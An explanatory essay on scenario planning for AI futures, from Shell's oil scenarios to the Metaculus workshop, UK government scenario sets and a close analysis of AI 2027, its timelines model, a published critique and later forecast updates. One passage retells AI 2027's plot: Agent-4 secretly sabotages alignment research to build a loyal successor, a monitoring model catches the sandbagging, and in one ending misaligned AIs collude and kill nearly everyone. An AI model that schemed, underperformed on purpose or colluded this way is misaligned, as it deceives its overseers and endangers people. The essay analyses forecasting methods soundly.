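# Scenario planning for AI futures: AI 2027, Intelligence Rising and similar exercises

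## What scenario methods are, and how sets of AI scenarios are built

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners describe several ways events could unfold, then ask what they would do in each. Military analysts and an oil company shaped the practice in the decades after the Second World War. Researchers, think tanks and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence, where experts disagree about how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it could become.

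A scenario describes one way the future could go and the steps that lead there. A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that other people can later score. "There is a 15% chance that governments limit the computing power used to train AI by 2027" is a forecast, because people can check whether the limits were in place by then. A story in which governments impose such limits after a cyberattack is a scenario. It doesn't say how likely the limits are, so its writer isn't wrong if governments never impose them.

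AI scenarios use a few common terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and much of the debate is about how fast this would happen. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

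### From nuclear war to oil prices

The magazine *strategy+business* traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the American research institute RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar method in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the American school came to attach probabilities to its outcomes, while the French school wrote more about what ought to happen. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell knew both schools but followed neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible.

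Shell had reason to look for a new method because its computerised planning system, introduced in 1965, looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who helped to build Shell's scenario practice, argued that forecasts are often right because the world often does not change, but that they fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes the alternative as separating what is already settled from what is still open. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. Shell's planners looked for the same kind of consequence in oil. In every scenario they drew up in 1971, Iran's reserves fell steeply relative to its output, which gave Iran a motive to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell's managers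 had already thought about such a world, although they had not been told when to expect it.

That success story comes largely from insiders. Wack ran the exercise, and Wilkinson and Kupers both used to work for Shell. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), an academic history, proposes that the company also used its scenarios to answer claims by oil-producing states and the Club of Rome that oil was limited. Wilkinson and Kupers themselves report that Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and that the company came close to closing the scenario operation at least three times.

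The case for scenarios is strongest where people dispute the probabilities themselves. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British officials, distinguishes risk, which more data and better calculation can pin down, from uncertainty about what the possible outcomes even are, which they cannot resolve. Scenarios also let two officials who disagree about the odds of a fast takeoff work through the same story about one, because neither has to defend it as a position.

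### Three methods, and what detail costs

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the ways people have tried to picture AI's future, from novels and expert polls to games. Three of them matter most for policy work: writing a set of contrasting futures, writing one story in close detail (as *AI 2027* does), and having people play the decision-makers to see what they do (as in the game Intelligence Rising).

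A detailed scenario is vivid and easy to argue with because it spells out every step. It is also unlikely to come true in full, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the chance drops to about 12%. Adding a detail cannot raise the probability, however natural the detail sounds. An author can therefore reasonably think each step is likely and still expect the scenario as a whole not to happen.

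Dates hide a second trap. Take a forecaster who spreads belief about some AI milestone over the coming years like this (the numbers are invented):

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arrives in this year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that it has arrived by year's end | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 70% | |

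The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028 (the final 30% is spread thinly over many years). The median, the year by which the chance passes one half, is 2030. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail on one side, since the milestone could come decades late but not decades early. If the forecaster now writes a story in which the milestone arrives in the most likely year, readers may well take 2028 as the prediction, even though the forecaster thinks it 70% likely that the milestone comes later.

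### The scenario matrix

The simplest way to build a set of futures is the scenario matrix. Planners choose two major uncertainties, give each two outcomes, and combine them into four worlds. Wack tried this in France in 1970, with natural gas either plentiful or scarce and the government either opening the oil market or leaving it alone. He was disappointed because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies that managers couldn't use. The matrix never became central at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, made it famous by promoting it later as a consultant.

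In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, including experienced forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. The workshop applied a matrix to AI and added an element that Wack's lacked. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) sets out the procedure.

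The organisers began with two areas of uncertainty. One was the speed of takeoff, together with the related question of whether a single AI system or many would lead. The other was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete. From these they wrote four worlds of 2030, which fit a grid roughly as follows:

| | Slow takeoff or none, many systems | Fast takeoff, one system ahead |
|---|---|---|
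| **Cooperation** | The Pause Perdures | Gatekeeper |
| **Competition** | Accelerando, Diminuendo | Crash on Takeoff |

In The Pause Perdures, society has chosen to stop AI development at about the level of GPT-5, then expected to be OpenAI's next model. In Gatekeeper, an international body controls the only superintelligence and a global agreement prevents rivals. In Accelerando, Diminuendo, companies and governments gradually hand more decisions to AI systems. Life seems good for a while, but by 2030 the human population is falling and most people don't know it. In Crash on Takeoff, a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, humans drop out of the process in 2029, and humanity is extinct a year later.

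Experts then worked backwards, naming and ranking developments that would make one world or another more likely (the report calls these indicators or drivers). For the top twenty or so, the organisers listed policies that the US government could adopt and steps that leading laboratories could take together. They turned these into forecasting questions, mostly in conditional pairs. Some pairs were about how likely a policy was with and without a certain event, and others about how likely a dangerous outcome was with and without a policy.

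One pair of estimates concerns recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself in repeated rounds. Participants had in mind programs that repeatedly call a language model and rewrite their own software. They put the chance of this at 90% if governments left access to language models alone and 67% if governments restricted such calls. They gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of existing by 2027. If the restrictions caused the whole difference, a campaign that raised their chance from 7% to 17% would lower the overall chance of self-improvement by about 2.3 percentage points. But if governments passed such restrictions, people would probably already be alarmed and cautious in other ways, so the restrictions may not account for the whole difference.

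Another pair of forecasts concerned limits on the computing power used in training. The forecasters gave a 51% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 in one case and 68% in the other. The report doesn't label the two figures, but 68% presumably applies to the world with limits, because the figures appear in a note to a sentence saying that limits would raise the number of leading laboratories. The participants reasoned that the richest companies could no longer race ahead by buying more chips. But elsewhere the report gives a median estimate of four actors at the forefront of transformative AI, with an upper quartile of seven, which is hard to reconcile with even odds on more than ten. The questions may have concerned different moments, or different small groups may have answered them.

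On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers to treat the figures as having "low to moderate resilience". The forecasts also depend on how terms are defined. The median forecast for a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 was 80%, but the bar was low, since a disaster would qualify if it drew a public statement of concern from a single senior minister in one of five major powers.

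### The Pause Perdures, seen from 2026

One group at the workshop wrote out a concrete path to the paused world. In this scenario, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a model of that level to hack and blackmail politicians in five countries, using both real and faked material. Resignations and suicides follow. An international police team uncovers the plot, and the outcry lets the United States lead the world towards a treaty against training runs above a certain size. China resists at first, then signs to regain access to advanced chips.

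The date for GPT-5 was nearly exact, as OpenAI released it in August 2025. The group was badly wrong about China, which it assumed would be at least five years behind the best language models and still have no match for GPT-4 when the pause began. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. The Government Office for Science writes that China has since become the leader in open-weight systems (models that anyone can download) and that America's uncontested lead is over. The pause did not happen either. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the software tasks that the best models could finish in about half of attempts grew from those that take a skilled person roughly four minutes to those that take twelve hours.

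The story was one illustration of one of four possible worlds, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The forecasts from the same workshop can fairly be judged as predictions. Participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and DeepSeek had done so two years before then. The story's error does weaken any plan built on it. In the story, the treaty worked because China was far behind and needed what Washington controlled. A China close to the frontier has less reason to sign, so the group's path to a pause loses its main source of leverage.

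### Sets with more than two uncertainties

Later teams found two axes too few. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and gave each of them two endings:

| Scenario | Endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
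| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The Centre for Future Generations team presents its five scenarios on a chart, with speed of progress on one axis and concentration of development on the other, but concedes that these dimensions are "not precisely defined". It built the scenarios from a list of 25 factors rather than from the two axes. The team kept nine factors that seemed both important and fairly independent, and phrased each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions allow 512 combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten clusters, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. Foresight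 specialists call this method morphological analysis. It let the team treat China's lag as one of nine things that could vary, whereas the Pause Perdures group had written that lag into its story.

The British government used a related technique for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Officials took five uncertainties with two extremes each, cut the 32 combinations to the 13 that were internally consistent, and had experts vote for the final five. They left out any benign future because they wanted hard cases for policy. The June 2026 edition makes job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and again has five scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI comes to match most people at most mental tasks. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them, and misaligned systems gain control of critical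 infrastructure. The new edition added the fairly hopeful Augmented Growth for balance. All five leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

### What a set leaves out, and what to do with the rest

The choice of uncertainties determines which futures can appear in a set of scenarios. The Metaculus organisers put the speed of takeoff and the number of leading systems on one axis, so no square represented a fast takeoff with several closely matched rivals. More elaborate methods still involve such a choice, but at the filtering stage. The Centre for Future Generations dropped every future in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did not think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more useful for policy-makers to think about. That choice is defensible, but a reader who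 saw only the finished set could easily conclude that open models lead to large-scale misuse. The British authors generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. They acknowledge that law, habit and distrust could leave very capable systems largely unused, but none of their five scenarios is built around that possibility.

Neither team attached likelihoods to its scenarios, so a minister with a limited budget cannot learn from them which future to prepare for first. Readers tend to assign likelihoods themselves. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers took the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the planners usually wrote two. Readers of the British set, which has slow, continuing and runaway trajectories, may treat the continuing one the same way.

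The usual advice is to test a plan against every scenario instead of choosing one, see where it fails, and prefer measures that work in all of them. The first British set listed a few of these "low regret" areas, including AI skills and international collaboration. The advice is good because it exposes plans that depend on a single future without saying so, but it helps less with expensive precautions against one bad outcome. A measure might cost £1 billion, prevent £10 billion of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in the other four scenarios. On average, it would pay for itself only if Take-Off were more than 10% likely. Testing it against all five scenarios would show where it helps, but somebody would still have to estimate that probability. Of these three projects, only the Metaculus workshop asked its participants for probabilities.

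## How AI 2027 was written and what its dates rested on

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story rather than a set of contrasting futures. The story starts in mid-2025, goes month by month through 2027 and splits in two only in October of that year. The authors published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a new non-profit that forecasts AI. The online text calls the story a best guess and gives its goal as predictive accuracy. Although it is a scenario, readers can fairly judge much of it as a forecast.

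### From first draft to two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had been a governance researcher at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a simpler scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he foresaw AI models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The AI Futures Project cites this record as a reason to take AI 2027 seriously, while conceding that he got many things wrong. However, the record consists of one scenario, and the assessment comes from Kokotajlo's own organisation.

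Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, said in a podcast interview that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo (Filan, 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

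The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

This process led them to the ending in which humanity dies. They then went back to the decision in October 2027 and wrote a second branch, partly to show what success might look like. Lifland also worried that, with only one ending, readers would think the authors were more certain than they were. For a while the team tried to write a happy ending in which alignment takes more than a few months to solve, but could not make the international politics believable.

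An author who picks the likeliest event at every step ends up with a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The author leaves it out every time because it probably won't happen that month, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%. The authors tried to describe what they thought most likely for major matters, such as timing and government involvement, and to keep the overall amount of upheaval realistic. They expected many of the details to be wrong, and Lifland now thinks they probably included too few surprises.

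### A game that starts in April 2027

The team's tabletop exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best engineers' coding work faster than they can and is cheap enough to run as many copies. China has stolen the model and can run its own version.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project thinks governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before somebody automates research engineering, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out. It expects governments to consider extreme moves after that, and would rather watch people make those moves in games. Most games end with superintelligence. Players always launch cyberattacks, China sometimes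 invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

Researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists have played the game, so the authors have probably learned something about how such people would react to a superhuman coder. The game can't show whether one will exist by April 2027, because it assumes that one will.

### The story and its supports

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its coding agents let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China, short of advanced chips, pools its companies' research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. After the theft, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to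 explain what would happen if China kept going.

In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder, in March 2027. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one part of research. With Agent-3's help, OpenBrain creates Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. By September the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

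By this time the models no longer reason in English, and people cannot follow their thinking. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself, so it secretly does poor work on alignment research. Agent-3, which monitors it, notices that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts their internal computation, as if the noise had interrupted deliberate sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

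In AI 2027's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company and the government. America and China then fill special economic zones with robot factories and arm themselves on their AIs' advice. In 2029 they make peace by agreeing to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor. Both AIs are misaligned, however, and have actually made the deal with each other. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

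In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president forces five American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned model. A deal with China follows here too, with an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one. Lifland agrees that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect to be, since OpenBrain has only a few months to check that its methods work.

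The evidence behind these steps varies a great deal:

| Step in the story | Date | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents speed up AI research | 2025–2026 | Data: past trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, extended forward |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | Judgement, with a supporting forecast of company security |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | A model of how fast AI takes on longer tasks, with key inputs set by judgement |
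| Superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence | August to December 2027 | A model: the time human researchers would need, shortened by the estimated help from AI |
| Agent-4 schemes and OpenBrain finds out | September 2027 | Judgement |
| The vote and both endings | October 2027 onwards | Judgement, informed by tabletop exercises |

AI 2027 says its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 AI changes the trends being extended. It says the progression during 2027 from engineer-level AI to AI that beats everyone at everything could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals chosen for Agent-4, which alone makes the exact story unlikely.

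### The year came before the model

The AI 2027 team had the year in mind before it ran the models in the technical supplements, though readers who see the story beside them could easily assume it was written to fit the models' results. When work began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2027. He thought AI was already very good at most things apart from long projects, and that companies had not yet trained it much on those. He also could not find a benchmark that would still challenge AI after 2027 if trends continued.

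The timelines model came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the authors mostly left the dates alone. The takeoff forecast did influence how far apart they placed the later milestones. Otherwise, according to Lifland, the two supplements mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

By publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year but no longer its median. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that contains the model, gives Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder as 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's as 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The AI Futures Project added a note about this to the story's introduction in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

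### The arithmetic of the time-horizon model

The simpler of the supplement's two models uses time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, the starting horizon was 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both guesses are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

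Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes 10. If every doubling takes the same time *T*, the wait is the number of doublings *n* multiplied by *T*. Lifland and Jurkovic set *T* at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and a faster recent pace of about 3.5.

They also considered a curve on which each doubling takes a fraction *d* less time than the one before. The first takes *T*, the second *T*(1 − *d*), the third *T*(1 − *d*)², and so on. Together, *n* doublings take

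*T* × (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ) / *d*

This total never exceeds *T*/*d*, however large *n* becomes. Lifland and Jurkovic set *d* at 0.1, so the limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Forty-five months from March 2025 is December 2028, so an AI on this curve reaches every horizon, however long, by then.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time than the last |
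|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Any length at all | No limit | No limit | Less than 45 months |

If the time horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need rises from 10 years to 1,000, its predicted arrival comes two and a half years later on the steady curve and four months later on the accelerating one. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the required horizon, on which the two forecasters differed by a factor of 80.

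Lifland gave the steady and accelerating curves 45% each and left 10% for a curve that slows down. Jurkovic gave the same three curves 50%, 40% and 10%. A computer then ran the calculation many times with varying inputs, including first doubling times mostly between 2.5 and 9 months. Each run added a few months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. Each run also allowed for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime, which brings the dates forward considerably. The median of Lifland's runs was August 2027, whereas his central estimates without this speedup would put the coder in 2028 on the accelerating curve and 2031 on the steady one.

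AI 2027's accelerating curve rested on both evidence and intuition. METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024, although on few data points. The intuition is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI that can plan and correct itself through a 100-year project has little left to learn before it can manage a 500-year one, whereas moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many separate skills. Lifland also argues that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is "maybe the biggest limitation of the time horizon thing".

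### A physicist reads the code

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines the supplement and its code. The critique's central complaint is about the 45-month ceiling. On the accelerating curve, a superhuman coder could arrive before 2030 even if AI started at a nanosecond of work and needed to reach a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

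Titotal accepts that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful over a short range if there are good grounds for it, but finds the grounds here weak. One argument in AI 2027 was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. But if older models were held longer before release, true progress has been slower than release dates suggest, which counts against acceleration. AI 2027 also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. A cut of 10% per doubling does imply roughly that, but titotal doubts the premise, because an amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long project, while a year-long one requires experience, and AI companies have far fewer examples of long projects to train on.

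The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal extended the model's formula for how much AI speeds up research back in time, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI in those years was between 3% and 30%. With the speedup included, the central accelerating curve did not match METR's historical measurements at all.

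The story's website showed a rising curve of time horizons that had not come from the forecasting model, though Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. He and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph as new AI models came out. Its caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15% instead of 10%, and the version on the website left out METR's two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse.

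Lifland preferred the supplement's second model, which begins with the date when AI will max out RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and then adds time for the gaps between such tests and real work. The supplement fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never uses it. The forecasters had typed in their own dates. (The supplement did list those dates, and titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood after noticing them.)

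To show how little could be concluded from METR's 11 data points, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, although some fit only if the earlier points are dismissed. The curves' predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. METR's own straight-line trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

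Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and he replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 under a scheme that pays people for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, and in December 2025 the project replaced it with a curve the model had actually produced. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the second model. They also promised to make clear that even the "steady" curve accelerates once AI starts helping with research.

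Lifland and his co-author kept the accelerating curve. Lifland conceded that the exact formula was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. He wrote that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. He had already revised the model after suggestions from another reader, which moved its medians to 2029 and 2030 and left a chance of roughly 25–40% for 2027 or earlier. He and his co-author at first said that titotal's points would not shift their overall median much, but Lifland later added that they might. He has moved further from titotal on acceleration, and by 2026 he put its probability at about 90%.

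More fundamentally, Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed with titotal about what a model is for. They held that theirs was the least bad forecast of its kind and challenged others to do better. They argued that anyone predicting AGI has to estimate things nobody has measured, and that publishing the estimates lets other people find the errors. But titotal argued that extra parameters without data make a model worse, because they give its authors more places to put in the answer they expect. The critic accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to "people treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and making life decisions based on them.

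Publishing the code worked as the authors said it would, since titotal could not have found the faults without it. But the model adds little independent support for 2027, because its date depends so heavily on a 10% chosen by intuition and its authors built it after they had settled on the year. It shows that 2027 follows from assumptions that some informed people hold. Without the assumed acceleration, and with everything else unchanged, the forecast for the coder moves noticeably later. The project has since reduced its reliance on that assumption. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds a method that starts from how much AI speeds up coding work and depends far less on acceleration.

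## How AI 2027 has fared, and whether such stories should guide policy

The AI 2027 team filled its story with numbers so that people could check them later. In February 2026, two team members did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for the measurable predictions, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. The story had valuations of $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that figure by October. The rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

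| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind |

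Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so their model gave slightly later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

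They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As the story had predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. Coding agents also caught on, although not especially through the workplace chat programs the story had suggested.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast when they arrived at 65%, and the figure depends on how they weighted the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse guide. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. The safest reading is that AI advanced more slowly than in the story, but at more than half the pace.

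Other forecasters made a similar mistake about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The AI Futures Project helped write that analysis too. A more independent check may come from Metaculus, which in June 2025 opened forecasting questions on the story's milestones. According to Christian Williams's *Forecast AI 2027* (2025), the project's team advised on the questions, but anyone can answer them.

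### Later, then sooner

The team's own forecasts moved away from 2027 and then back towards it. The table gives median dates, except in the last row. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
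|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. They now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change rested on judgement, like the settings titotal had criticised in the original model.

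In August the team said its dates had moved only slightly earlier, and that it was more confident in them because three methods now gave similar answers. The simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's central estimate is that they work twice as fast with AI, a gain of 100%. He expects that gain to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that level would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

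The starting figure is uncertain. METR measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to 2027.

The bigger change came in November, and METR was again the main source. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In the AI 2027 scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later.

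METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Across that range, the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at 1.2 to 2.4 times, so the evidence is compatible with a fairly modest effect.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The team concluded that something in the model was wrong but could not work out what. It then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Most of the simple extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the new estimate, gave February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others because it comes from the few extreme runs of a model that had just failed.

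All of AI 2027's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Reality could be five months ahead of the story without having matched its overall pace, because the five months refer only to how much AI is now speeding up AI development at one company, while the 70–90% figure covers many measures. That acceleration drives the events of 2027 in the story, so it is a better guide to what comes next than old test scores, but it is also much harder to measure. In February the team had judged that AI's contribution to research was behind the story, after lowering its own estimate for early 2025.

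### Two kinds of critic

AI 2027 reached far more people than its authors expected. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, endorsed it. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), although there is no public sign that it changed any of his decisions. Some people who were already worried about superintelligence found it too hopeful. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by a writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praised the work but considered the "race" ending the only realistic one.

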